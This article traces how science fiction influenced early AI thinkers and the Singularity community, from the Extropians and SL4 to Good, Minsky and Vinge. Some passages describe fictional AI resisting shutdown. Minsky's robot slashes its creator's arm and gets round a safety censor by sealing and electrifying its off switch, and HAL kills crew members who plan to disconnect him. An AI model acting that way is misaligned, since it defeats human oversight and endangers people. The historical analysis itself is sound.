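# How science fiction shaped expectations of artificial intelligence and the Singularity community

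## What the Singularity community was and how it met science fiction

The Singularity community was a loose network of programmers, philosophers, economists and writers who expected technology to produce minds greater than human ones, quite possibly within a few decades. It began in the late 1980s around a small magazine in Los Angeles and moved onto email lists in the 1990s. By 2009 it had a research institute, an annual conference and two blogs. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did much to make the danger of advanced AI a subject of public debate, wrote for its lists before either was well known.

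The Singularity community had close ties to science fiction. Vernor Vinge, who gave the Singularity its name, was a mathematician and computer scientist who also wrote novels, and members of the community's mailing lists discussed science fiction alongside cryptography, space travel and freezing the dead. It is harder to tell whether reading science fiction shaped their beliefs or only appealed to people who already held them.

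### The basic ideas

Vinge's Singularity is the point at which smarter-than-human intelligence appears and the future becomes much harder to predict. An intelligence explosion is one way to reach it. The British statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would design an even better one, which would do the same, leading to rapid, repeated improvement. The result would be a superintelligence, an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field.

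Members of the community long disagreed about how fast this would happen. In a hard takeoff, AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence in a very short time, while in a soft takeoff it gets there gradually. The difference matters because a hard takeoff would leave people little chance to notice and correct a mistake.

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to exceed human biological limits. *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* (Hughes, 2002) quotes an early definition, from 1990, by the philosopher Max More, who wrote of "philosophies that seek to guide us towards a posthuman condition". More expected help from brain science, life extension, nanotechnology, space habitats and "artificial ultraintelligence". Many transhumanists also hoped for uploading, or copying a person's mind into a computer.

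Members did not always keep these ideas apart. Hughes found that More's followers understood the Singularity as a general rupture in social life that some mixture of genetic, computing and nano-scale technologies would bring about. This is much wider than Vinge's definition, and the difference matters when someone claims that "the Singularity" came from a particular book.

### The groups and their members

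More, born Max O'Connor, studied at Oxford and helped start cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later) in England. He then moved to the University of Southern California for a doctorate, where he met another graduate student, Tom Bell, who wrote as T. O. Morrow. In 1988 the two published the first issue of *Extropy*. Early issues were subtitled "Vaccine for Future Shock". They used "extropy" to mean the opposite of entropy. *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1996) defined it as a measure of such things as intelligence, information, energy and growth, and called Extropianism the philosophy that seeks to increase it. Their politics were strongly libertarian.

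The Extropians started an email list in 1991. Hughes dates their non-profit, the Extropy Institute, to 1992, while *The Subculture*, another account of the movement, gives 1990 and names the futurist FM-2030 as a third founder. The institute held its first conference in Sunnyvale, California, in 1994, where the roboticist Hans Moravec gave the keynote on how robots would inevitably supersede humans. Extropy Institute's *Extro Conferences* lists further meetings up to 2005, and Hughes noted that each one he knew of had drawn more prominent scientists, futurists and science fiction authors. The board closed the institute in 2006, declaring its mission essentially complete.

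The number of Extropians depends on who is counted. *The Subculture* describes a community growing from a few dozen people to a couple of hundred around the time of the institute's founding. The magazine had several thousand subscribers before it moved to the Web in 1997, according to *The Extropian Creed*, an essay on the website of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Hughes says the main list and its regional and topical offshoots had thousands of subscribers over a decade. Far fewer people posted. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* originally covered about 130,000 messages by some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, or around 45 messages a day. Traffic was uneven. In *Extropians List Statistics 5/23 (fwd)*, Wilson (1994) forwarded figures to another list showing 24 messages from 21 people between 23 May and 3 June 1994, and remarked on how quiet the Extropians list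 had become.

Hughes reports a poll of list members from early 2002. More than 80 per cent of respondents were male, more than half were under thirty, and 56 per cent called themselves some kind of libertarian or anarchist. Their average prediction for the next upheaval that would radically reshape humanity's future was 2017, though 21 per cent expected no single event. Because respondents volunteered, the poll describes active members better than the thousands who only read the list.

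In April 1999 Yudkowsky, then nineteen, set up his own mailing list for "Singularitarians". Another Extropian, Mark Plus, had coined the word in 1991 for anybody who believed in the Singularity, but Yudkowsky used it for people working to bring it about. In the announcement, *LIST*, Yudkowsky (1999) called the Extropians list "the original parent of this list" and repeated three complaints about it: too little talk of what to do now, nobody with the resources to do it, and too many poor posts. He wanted to attract "Internet tycoons or science-fiction authors or AI researchers". He counted novelists, along with webmasters, as popularizers, and hoped that they and the researchers would learn from each other how to give the public accurate information. Debates about whether a given future was desirable were to stay on the Extropians list.

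SL4 followed within a year. Yudkowsky named the list after the top level of his scale of how radical a technology a person can consider calmly. LessWrong's *history of less wrong* places its creation around 2001, but Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the first email to 6 February 2000, and a dated email is stronger evidence. Reliable subscriber figures are lacking. SL4 was a moderated list with a narrower subject, and it kept close ties to the older group. When its members held their first online chat in February 2002, Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, thanked the Extropy Institute for the use of its server.

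In July 2000 Yudkowsky and the Internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It was very small at first, and its original purpose was to hasten the Singularity.

Robin Hanson, an economist and veteran Extropian, started Overcoming Bias in November 2006 as a group blog about errors in human reasoning. Rice's timeline names 21 contributors from one of the earliest snapshots of the site. At least four of them (Hanson, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the programmer Hal Finney) had been on the Extropians list, judging by the participants More names in a comment on the Roots of Progress newsletter. In February 2009 Yudkowsky used his own posts from the blog to start LessWrong, a discussion site with open membership, which soon became far larger than its predecessors. In 2011, a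 member who proposed shutting down the moribund SL4 estimated that LessWrong was about a thousand times as active.

Some individuals followed the same route. The *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* shows that Dai, a programmer and cryptographer, wrote on the Extropians list from 1997 to 2003, on SL4 from 2002 to 2008, and on LessWrong from 2009. *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* describes joining the Extropians in the late 1990s, moving with Yudkowsky to SL4 and its chat channel, drifting away during a lull, and coming back for Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. These people already knew one another's arguments, so an idea or a reading habit from 1997 could easily turn up on a new website ten years later.

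By then the term "Singularity" had spread beyond the community, and a 2005 book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil had popularised it. In February 2009, in *Google, NASA and Kurzweil to found "Singularity University"*, Riikonen (2009) reposted to the SL4 mailing list a press report that Google and NASA were backing a school for futurists under Kurzweil. He asked whether anyone knew more about it.

| Year | Event |
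|---|---|
| 1942 | Isaac Asimov publishes "Runaround", the first story to state his Three Laws of Robotics |
| 1965 | I. J. Good describes the intelligence explosion |
| 1981 | Vernor Vinge publishes the novella *True Names* |
| 1983 | Vinge writes of a coming "singularity" in *Omni* magazine |
| 1986 | Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* appears |
| 1988 | Max More and T. O. Morrow publish the first issue of *Extropy* |
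| 1991 | The Extropians open their email list |
| 1993 | Vinge presents "The Coming Technological Singularity" |
| 1994 | The Extropy Institute holds its first conference |
| 1999 | Eliezer Yudkowsky opens the Singularitarian list |
| 2000 | SL4 begins in February; the Singularity Institute follows in July |
| 2005 | Ray Kurzweil publishes *The Singularity Is Near* |
| 2006 | The Extropy Institute closes; the first Singularity Summit takes place; Robin Hanson starts Overcoming Bias |
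| 2008 | Hanson and Yudkowsky debate the intelligence explosion on Overcoming Bias |
| 2009 | Yudkowsky starts LessWrong |

### Influence and resemblance

Fiction can affect a field in at least four ways. It can bring people in. Keep and Douglas, in *The Origin of Tech Species*, trace the cryonics pioneer Robert Ettinger's inspiration to "The Jameson Satellite", a 1931 magazine story about a man whose frozen brain wakes in a robot body. Fiction can also supply ideas, as when *True Names* gave the cypherpunks, a group of privacy-minded programmers who overlapped with the Extropians, a picture of what a computer network might become. It can supply words and images, such as "robot", which comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* And it can affect how outsiders judge the field, as when someone hears a warning about AI and thinks of *The Terminator*.

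Any one of these can happen without the others. A programmer may enter the field because of a novel and then reject everything in it. Using the word "robot" doesn't mean accepting Čapek's plot, in which the robots destroy humanity.

A person's own testimony is the most direct evidence of influence, since readers generally know what they have read, but people tidy their memories and much testimony is second-hand. Ettinger's own account, for example, would be stronger evidence than the report by Keep and Douglas, who dislike the movement. In the same comment, More says that the novelist Charles Stross credited the Extropians list with the many ideas in his novel *Accelerando*. If so, the list influenced the fiction, but it would take Stross's own words to confirm this. Testimony can also count against fiction's influence. *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* guesses that the path to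 the Extropians led from the technology news site Slashdot, with nanobots or cryonics as the attraction, and mentions no novel.

A shared invented word is stronger evidence of influence than a shared idea, because two people are unlikely to invent the same word independently. But it shows only that there was contact, perhaps indirect, and not how much of the thinking was borrowed along with the word.

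The dates of texts can rule out an influence, because nobody can borrow from a story that does not exist yet, but they cannot establish one on their own. They can also correct observers' accounts. In 2002 Hughes, who could observe the Extropians directly, credited the concept of the Singularity to Vinge's 1993 essay. But Vinge had used the word in print in 1983, and in 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technological progress seeming to approach "some essential singularity" in human history. The public record of the Extropians' list lacks the early discussions, which would be the most useful. Subscribers agreed to keep those discussions private, and the messages in the public archive begin only in 1996, five years after the list started.

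The remaining evidence is resemblance, which people cite most often. John W. Campbell's story "The Last Evolution" (1932) has machines that design better machines, and Good described the same process in 1965. This match supports borrowing only to the extent that it is more likely if Good borrowed the idea than if he worked it out himself, and anyone who grants that machines could one day do engineering could easily reach the same conclusion. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a borrower would produce the match nine times in ten and an independent thinker six times in ten. Finding the match would then multiply the odds of borrowing by only 1.5. In practice the match is even weaker evidence, because magazines printed thousands of stories about machines, and a historian who searches them afterwards will find a forerunner for almost anything. The idea could also be reached without fiction.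 In a 1948 lecture, von Neumann started from the fact that living things evolve from simpler ancestors and concluded that a sufficiently complicated automaton could build one more complicated than itself.

This exercise assumes that one can tell fiction from argument, which is impossible with Samuel Butler. In June 1863 Butler, then a young sheep farmer in New Zealand, published a letter in a Christchurch newspaper under the title "Darwin among the Machines". He applied the theory of evolution, less than four years in print, to engines and clocks. He wrote that machines were improving much faster than animals, that people were doing the breeding for them, and that people would eventually stand to machines as horses and dogs stand to people. The letter closes with a call to destroy every machine. Butler signed it with an invented name, and it is unclear how seriously he meant it. Two years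 later he argued in the same paper that machines are better understood as extra limbs of the human body.

Butler put both arguments into his 1872 novel *Erewhon*. Its narrator finds a country whose people wrecked their machinery because a scholar persuaded them that it would evolve and supplant them. He copies out long passages from the scholar's treatise, along with the reply of an opponent who saw machines as extra limbs. Some reviewers thought Butler was making fun of Darwin, which he denied in the preface to the second edition. Alan Turing cited *Erewhon* in a 1951 talk when he suggested that machines would at some stage take control. This is good evidence by the tests above, because it names the book in a dated text, and it shows that a novel reached one of the founders of computing. But the part Turing cited was an argument about evolution that Butler had first published as a letter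 to a newspaper.

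## Science fiction and the first AI researchers

Turing mentioned *Erewhon* in passing, but Marvin Minsky, who was fifteen years younger, read little except science fiction. He trained as a mathematician, helped organise the 1956 Dartmouth College workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name, and in 1959 co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. When Discover magazine asked him whether science fiction had influenced his work, he replied that it was "about the only thing I read". He said general fiction was mostly about people getting into trouble and ruining their lives, while science fiction was about everything else.

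That tells us about Minsky's habits but not what he took from them. He was more specific about Isaac Asimov. In a short note introducing two chapters cut from his own novel, Minsky (1992) said he hoped to put the leftover material into another book, and that the only title that seemed right was Asimov's word "Robopsychology". In Asimov's stories, a robopsychologist works out why a robot with apparently sound instructions is behaving strangely. Minsky thought his chapters dealt with the same problems, which he summed up as how to keep a robot, or a person, from going insane.

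By his own account, then, Minsky shared a word and a research problem with Asimov. He didn't say when he first read Asimov, either in the interview or in the note, which he wrote in his sixties, 36 years after Dartmouth. The stories may have led him to the problem, or he may have been working on it already and recognised it in them. Discover also lists Asimov among the people Minsky influenced, but gives no example.

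### Minsky's own novel

The novel was *The Turing Option* (1992), which Minsky wrote with the science fiction author Harry Harrison, an old friend. Harrison had liked *The Society of Mind*, Minsky's book on how thinking could arise from many simple processes working together, and told him that a novel could bring its ideas to more readers. Harrison drafted the plot and Minsky supplied the technical material. Their hero, a brilliant programmer named Brian, builds the first AI with a human-like mind and then suffers a severe brain injury. Harrison and Minsky used the repair of Brian's brain to explain Minsky's theory. SF Encyclopedia's *Minsky, Marvin* describes the result as a melodramatic technothriller.

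The two missing chapters resemble a series of failed experiments. Brian asks his robot, Robin, to play chess, and a supervising program inside Robin adopts the goal of letting nothing interfere with the game. When Brian reaches for the off switch, the robot slashes his arm. A colleague suggests Asimov's First Law, under which a robot may not harm a human being or allow one to come to harm through inaction. Brian installs a "censor" to check each action Robin considers and block any that might hurt someone. Robin gets past it in two steps. It welds a metal plate over the switch, then wires the switch to a high-voltage line. The censor permits the wiring because the plate now covers the danger.

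Brian responds by giving the censor access to all of Robin's reasoning. The censor can now see further ahead, so it must also prevent harm from negligence. Robin therefore blunts every tool, cuts up the electrical cables and welds everything in the laboratory into a single mass that nobody could pick up and use as a club. In the last trial, Robin won't reveal a discovery about a robbery because the answer might disappoint the listener, who protests that silence will hurt him more. Unable to resolve the conflict, Robin deletes the file, then every other file that might cause pain, and finally itself. Brian concludes that simple commandments stop working once machines are this smart.

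Asimov also built plots around rules that misfire, and Minsky had plainly learned from him, but Minsky used such a plot to reject the rules as engineering. Harrison and the editor cut the chapters because they slowed the story down, so few readers of the novel would have known this. Minsky objected at the time but later decided they were right. He had turned to fiction to reach a larger audience, and writing for that audience meant losing some of his most careful technical thinking.

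### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

I. J. Good came to machine intelligence through war work. *A Conversation with I. J. Good* (Banks, 1996) records that he was the main statistician in codebreaking teams at Bletchley Park, including one under Turing, and that they used early electronic computers. Barrat writes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that Good and Turing talked there about intelligent machines and an automatic chess player.

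The best-known version of his argument is in Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It runs as follows:

1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
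5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The third step is stronger than it may look. If people designed the first such machine, and it is a better designer than they are, it should be able to improve on their work. The fourth step needs the extra assumption that each improvement makes the next one easy enough to find. If the difficulty of designing a better machine rises faster than the machines' design ability, the process slows down and there is no explosion.

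Good knew about this weakness. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he allowed that there might be a ceiling on machine intelligence, and suggested in a note that a very large brain might be impossible to organise, as businesses and countries can be. He still thought it "odds on" that no ceiling existed. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with that of a human baby would then be possible at many times the expense, and one with that of a baby Newton for only a little more. People could educate this last machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. By "explosive" development he meant progress far faster than any science had ever seen. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978. In his 1965 paper he said only that an ultraintelligent machine was more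 probable than not within the twentieth century.

Barrat complains that writers on the Singularity leave out the proviso in the fifth step, and organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* ends the sentence just before it. Without the proviso, Good sounds like a pure optimist. He did believe that human survival depended on building the machine early, but he also thought somebody would have to make sure it could be controlled.

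### Whether Good took the idea from stories

In a passage that flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces, Good followed his argument by remarking how curious it was "that this point is made so seldom outside of science fiction", and added that it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously. Elsewhere in the paper, he called his expectations real and urgent, and worthy of emphasis outside science fiction. He therefore knew that science fiction writers had made the point before him. These remarks are much better evidence of his contact with science fiction than the likeness between his paper and Campbell's "The Last Evolution".

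Good discussed one story in which a machine refuses to design a better machine because it doesn't want to lose its job. He replied that such a machine could gradually improve itself instead, by adding new equipment. He raised the same objection and gave much the same reply in his 1962 article, where he wrote of a "selfish" machine and mentioned no story. Fiction may well have given him this objection to answer, but it did not give him the reasoning in the five steps, which readers can check without knowing the stories.

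Good had the idea before he wrote the famous paper. According to the note flyingpenguin quotes, he based the paper on talks from October 1962 and January 1963, finished a first draft in April 1963 and amended it slightly in May 1964. He had already written down the paper's core idea in a 1959 report for IBM. In the extract Stafforini gives, Good writes that when a sufficiently good machine is put to work designing a better one, "an 'explosion' will clearly occur". He thought the outcome could be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. A note to the 1962 article cites this report and a page in a 1951 statistical journal.

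Good said that neural networks had led him to the idea of an intelligence explosion. Barrat, drawing on the interview with Banks, writes that Good read the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that mathematics could simulate the behaviour of neurons. In Barrat's account, Good then evaluated the Perceptron, an early pattern-recognising machine built on Hebb's ideas, for IBM. Barrat dates this evaluation to 1960 and the idea of the intelligence explosion to two years later. That is too late, since the IBM report on perceptrons, which already contains the idea, dates from June 1959. The earlier date fits Good's explanation well, because it means he wrote about the explosion while he was working on neural networks.

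Turing is another possible source. Muehlhauser (2012) places him before Good in a timeline of these ideas, quoting his 1951 prediction that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers". Turing had *Erewhon* in mind in that talk, so Butler's novel could have had some influence on Good through Turing, who was his friend. Nobody can now say how much fiction contributed, because Good had probably met the idea in stories before he wrote it down, but his technical work was also enough to lead him to it. Vinge later based his forecast on the paper by Good, who knew of similar ideas in fiction.

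Good's 1962 article also shows why a resemblance between fiction and research is not enough to establish influence. Good joked that if America and Russia built the first two machines, they would probably meet by satellite and decide to join together, which might be a route to world government. In 1966 the British novelist D. F. Jones published *Colossus*, in which American and Soviet defence computers link up and take control of the world. If the novel had come first, someone would probably have named it as Good's source.

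### The advisers to *2001*

Both researchers were involved in making Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), which Kubrick wrote with the novelist Arthur C. Clarke. In the film, HAL 9000, the computer that runs the spaceship, kills all but one of the crew, and the survivor shuts it down.

Virginia Tech's *In Memoriam* (2009) reports that Good went briefly to Hollywood in 1967 to advise Kubrick on scientific matters. The place may be wrong, as Kubrick shot the film at Borehamwood in England. Even if the date is also off by a year or two, the film cannot have given Good the idea of an intelligence explosion, because he had described it in 1959 and his paper was in print by 1965.

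The influence of AI researchers on science fiction is easy to document. IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good* notes that Clarke used the names of Good and Minsky to explain how HAL could think. In Clarke's novel *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the two men show in the 1980s how neural networks can grow automatically. Good had made a similar prediction in 1965, when he wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry.

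Accounts differ on what Minsky advised Kubrick about. SF Encyclopedia says that he advised on whether a talking, sentient computer was plausible by 2001. Minsky told Discover that he consulted on what the computer would look like and had nothing to do with the plot, and that Kubrick wouldn't tell him what HAL was going to do. Kubrick showed him an elaborate set covered in coloured labels. When Minsky called it beautiful, Kubrick pressed him for his real opinion. Minsky said that the computer would be lots of little black boxes, since it could find out what was in them by sending signals through their pins. Kubrick scrapped the set and built a simpler one.

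David Stork, a computer vision researcher who later edited a book about HAL, described a wider role for Minsky. In a tribute after Minsky's death in 2016, he wrote that Kubrick had questioned Minsky at length about what computers would probably be able to do in the year 2001 and, above all, what they would look like. According to Stork, Minsky expected rapid progress in making computers see, speak, reason and show common sense. The two accounts are compatible if Kubrick collected technical forecasts but kept the story to himself. Minsky's version deserves more weight on the details because Stork was reporting conversations that took place decades after the film, and he misdated work on his own book to around 1999, two years after it came out.

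Kubrick kept HAL's murders secret from Minsky, so Minsky's reputation supports the claim that an expert of the 1960s thought a machine with HAL's abilities possible by 2001, but not the use of the murders as a forecast. HAL acts against the astronauts after reading their lips as they discuss disconnecting him, and researchers had already worried about machines that people can't switch off. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) discusses HAL alongside Good's paper and another warning by Turing, from 1951, in which he imagined people keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments".

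### HAL as a yardstick

HAL made a convenient standard because he does so many things on screen. In *Learning about the Future from 2001*, the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram lists them: HAL talks, lip-reads, plays chess, recognises faces from sketches, comments on artwork, carries out psychological evaluations, reads sensors and cameras all over the ship, predicts when electronics will fail and shows human-like emotional responses. The story also gives HAL a date of birth, 12 January 1992 in the film and 1997 in the novel, so researchers had a deadline to measure their progress against.

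In *HAL's Legacy* (1997), the collection that Stork edited, specialists compared each of HAL's abilities with what computers could do. Chess was the clear success. Murray Campbell, who wrote that chapter, had helped to build Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov the same year. But HAL seems to play as a person does, while Deep Blue won by searching an enormous number of positions. Ray Kurzweil, whose company had made speech recognisers, wrote about speech. Computers could by then take dictation but not follow a conversation. Douglas Lenat wrote about common sense, the largest gap. He had been working since 1984 on a database of everyday facts, such as that people live in houses, and he argued that a machine would need a vast store of them before it could understand people as HAL does.

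In 1997, Stephen Wolfram went to a birthday party for HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in Urbana, Illinois, where HAL was built in the story. He was most struck by how low expectations for AI had become. As he remembered it, nobody in the 1960s yet thought that AI would be hard to create. At the party, hardly anyone would mention general AI, probably for fear of seeming eccentric, and people talked about specific problems instead. Because the film had not changed, it gave a fair measure of how far researchers had lowered their ambitions.

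By 2026, general-purpose AI systems can hold a spoken conversation, discuss a painting and interpret camera images. Specialised systems can play chess, recognise faces, lip-read and predict equipment failures. Some AI systems also express emotion, and people still dispute whether they feel anything.

HAL also drew people into the field. Stork wrote that the film deeply influenced him and most of his colleagues in AI and related areas, and that it led him to science and eventually to Silicon Valley. Wolfram saw it at the age of eight and kept its picture of a computerised future in mind for years. When he launched his question-answering system Wolfram|Alpha in 2009, he based its error message on HAL's refusal to obey an astronaut called Dave. Both men's accounts of themselves are believable, but Stork's claim about "most" of his colleagues is weaker, because the editor of a book on HAL will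 hear from many of HAL's admirers.

### What researchers read, and which robots they mention

For *What AI researchers read*, Sarah Dillon and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard interviewed twenty practising AI researchers in the United Kingdom about their leisure reading. They combined the answers with earlier evidence and identified six areas in which literature plays a role: research focus, career choice, community formation, science communication, ethical thinking and modelling how technology and society might develop together. Community formation is the least obvious of these and the most relevant to the later mailing lists, since having read the same novels can help strangers recognise shared interests even if none of them takes an idea from the books.

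The study was a pilot, and Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard offered the six areas as the basis for a classification. Twenty interviews can show that a role exists, but they are too few to show how common it is. If half of a random sample of twenty said a novel had affected their choice of career, the true share among all researchers could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 70 per cent. An effect that nobody in such a sample mentioned might still hold for one researcher in eight. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether AI researchers read more science fiction than, say, chemists or accountants do. Its interviewees worked in Britain in recent years, so their answers can reveal little about what motivated the founders in the 1950s.

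Counting references in published papers avoids relying on memory. In *Reflecting on the Presence of Science Fiction Robots in Computing Literature*, Omar Mubin and colleagues (2019) searched the research literature for 21 well-known fictional robots. They analysed 121 mentions and classed 60 as utopian, 40 as neutral and 21 as dystopian. WALL-E, the gentle rubbish-collecting robot of the 2008 Pixar film, had the most mentions, with 20. HAL had 15, R2-D2 from *Star Wars* 13, the android Data from *Star Trek* 12 and the Terminator two.

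On these figures, researchers who name a fictional robot are usually not pointing to a threat. Mubin and colleagues wondered whether engineers avoid dystopian examples out of nervousness or don't think of them. HAL appeared as both a dystopian and a utopian example. One paper treated him as a case of designers failing to rank a machine's goals properly, and another used him as a standard that its own chatbot had not reached. Most of the utopian mentions helped explain something to the reader, and fewer concerned inspiration. The count therefore measures which characters researchers expect their colleagues to recognise. It would miss an engineer who entered the field because of *The Terminator*, since they would have no reason to say so in a conference paper.

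Herbert Simon's reading was very different from Minsky's. Simon was an economist and political scientist who, with Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw, created the Logic Theorist in the mid-1950s. It proved theorems in logic and was arguably the first working AI program. For *A Humanities-Centered History of Early AI*, Wiscomb (2021) searched about 37,000 of Simon's documents and compared his writing with some 450 books from his library. Wiscomb found that Simon's formative works were Greek and Roman tragedies, which he loved and translated. Wiscomb connects them with Simon's first book, *Administrative Behavior*, and traces its idea of the individual as a decision-maker into the Logic Theorist. Simon later sought out the Argentine writer Jorge Luis Borges to talk about free will.

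Wiscomb's larger claim, that literary training profoundly shaped Simon's science, rests partly on similarities between the books Simon owned and the books he wrote, and resemblance doesn't prove influence. The donated library may also leave out his paperbacks. Simon's case is useful even without that claim, because he helped found the field with a background that owed little to robot stories, yet his expectations were as bold as those of any science fiction reader in it. In 1965, the year of Good's paper, he predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

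## How Vernor Vinge turned a problem in writing stories into a forecast

Vernor Vinge, unlike Herbert Simon, came to his forecast by writing science fiction. Vinge (1944–2024) taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University for thirty years, and for much of that time he wrote fiction mainly in the summers and at Christmas. He liked stories about the far future but kept running into the same problem when he wrote them. If technology keeps advancing, there will soon be minds smarter than any human author, and the author can't say what they would think or do. By 1993 Vinge had made this problem part of a forecast about the real world, with dates attached.

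### The early stories

In 1962, during his last year of high school, Vinge decided to write about the first man with a direct link between his mind and a computer. He recalled in *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* that the plot included preliminary experiments on chimpanzees, and that his younger sister told him everything else sounded dull, so he wrote about the chimpanzee instead. John W. Campbell, the author of "The Last Evolution" and by then the editor of the magazine *Analog*, published the story as "Bookworm, Run!" in March 1966.

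In the story, researchers have given a chimpanzee called Norman access to a computer that holds the Library of Congress and all the secrets of the United States government. Norman recalls the pass codes to escape from an underground base and the instructions to take off in a light aircraft, but he stalls it because he has never flown before. Vinge could write about Norman because Norman knew far more than Vinge did but was no wiser.

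Vinge planned to follow this with "the important story, the one with a human hero", but never did. In his 1987 collection *True Names and Other Dangers*, he recalled once trying something similar, which Campbell rejected, saying that Vinge couldn't write this story and neither could anyone else. Vinge wrote that he had extrapolated straightforwardly from technology and found himself "precipitated over an abyss", a line Leggiere quotes from the collection in *True Names...And Other Dangers* (1998).

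The title story, from 1981, went closer to the edge. In *Singular Visionary*, Kelly (1995) asked Vinge where he got the idea. Vinge described an evening in 1978 or 1979 when he had logged in to his university's computer from home and a stranger began typing messages to him. Each tried to work out who the other was. Vinge finally said he was a personality simulator and had to go, and afterwards thought he had just lived through a science fiction story.

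The hackers in *True Names* meet in an imaginary landscape of castles and spells, and each hides his legal name because anyone who learns it can betray him to the government. While fighting a mysterious opponent, two of them take over much of the world's computing power and briefly think far beyond the human range. Vinge conveys this by comparing the human part of his hero to "an insect wandering in the cathedral his mind had become". The hero then gives up the power, which lets the story go on. Leggiere also quotes Vinge's rule for writers, that the best they could do was "creep up on the Singularity and hang ten on its edge".

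The historian Janet Abbate credits *True Names* with inspiring a generation of computer scientists to think about online life in new ways. That influence came mostly from the story's hackers and network. Its few pages on superhuman thought mattered more to Vinge's later work.

### A panel, a column and an empty Earth

Vinge first used the word "singularity" for this idea in 1982, on a panel at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence rather than in one of his stories. He met the roboticist Hans Moravec there. In a 2008 interview published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), Vinge recalled that Moravec already knew the argument and agreed with it, but disliked the word. Moravec expected to take part in the change himself, and he thought it would look smooth and quite clear to a participant.

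In January 1983 Vinge put the idea into a 900-word column in the popular science magazine *Omni*. In his list *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls it "My first in-print fling at the Singularity". The extract in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* opens with a flat prediction that people will soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history will then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". Vinge added that this already troubled a number of science fiction writers, because it made realistic stories about an interstellar future impossible. To set a story more than a century ahead, he wrote, a writer needed a nuclear war in between to hold back progress enough that the world stayed intelligible.

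Vinge used a catastrophe of this kind in his novel *The Peace War* (1984). In the sequel, *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), he instead wrote about the Singularity without describing it, through a detective story with human characters. Both books feature "bobbles", spheres inside which time stops. A few hundred people who were inside bobbles during the twenty-third century come out to find that everyone else has vanished. Fifty million years later they are still arguing about the cause. Some think that humanity passed through the Singularity, and others suspect an alien attack. Those who entered their bobbles last can describe how fast technology was advancing when they left, but none of them saw what happened to everyone else.

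### The Zones of Thought

*A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) solves the problem by changing the laws of nature. In the novel, which shared the 1993 Hugo Award, the limits on intelligence and technology vary between regions of the galaxy. Vinge called these regions the Zones of Thought.

| Zone | Where it lies | What is possible there |
|---|---|---|
| Unthinking Depths | Around the galactic core | Not even human-level intelligence |
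| Slow Zone | Further out, including Earth | Human minds, but no superhuman machines and no travel faster than light |
| The Beyond | Further out again | Faster-than-light travel and very capable machines, which improve with distance from the core |
| The Transcend | The outermost region | Superhuman minds, known as Powers |

The Beyond is therefore the highest region in which beings of roughly human intelligence can live and trade as equals. A civilisation that wants to become greater moves into the Transcend and may turn into a Power. A Power is close to a god to those it leaves behind, and the scholars who study Powers call their subject applied theology. The mailing lists borrowed the terms "Power" and "applied theology".

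The plot begins when human researchers at the edge of the Transcend unknowingly wake a hostile Power, the Blight, which SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* describes as destroying every sentient culture in its path. Most of the action takes place far below, on a planet near the bottom of the Beyond, among children, traders and the Tines, doglike aliens who think in packs. The characters follow the crisis on a galactic message network that Salon's *Vernor Vinge, online prophet* (1999) compared to Usenet, the Internet's system of discussion groups. Although the Powers affect everything, the reader sees them mainly through what they do to lesser minds.

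The Zones let Vinge have both the galactic empires he had loved since childhood and the superhuman minds that he thought made them impossible. In a 2003 interview with Blaschke, in *Vernor Vinge*, he called the Zones "a very tunable restriction on progress". He also said that readers of technically careful science fiction could often spot the device an author had used to prevent superhuman minds from arriving, keep them out of the story or otherwise constrain them. No physicist thinks the galaxy works like this, so the book is not evidence about the future. But it does show how much Vinge thought he had to change to set a story with human characters among the stars.

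### What the 1993 essay claimed

Vinge presented "The Coming Technological Singularity" on 30–31 March 1993 at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored. Its abstract predicts that within thirty years people will have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era will end shortly after. The full text, on the web as *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), gives four routes to that point:

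1. Researchers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
2. Large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
3. People become so closely linked to computers that they count as superhumanly intelligent.
4. Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect itself.

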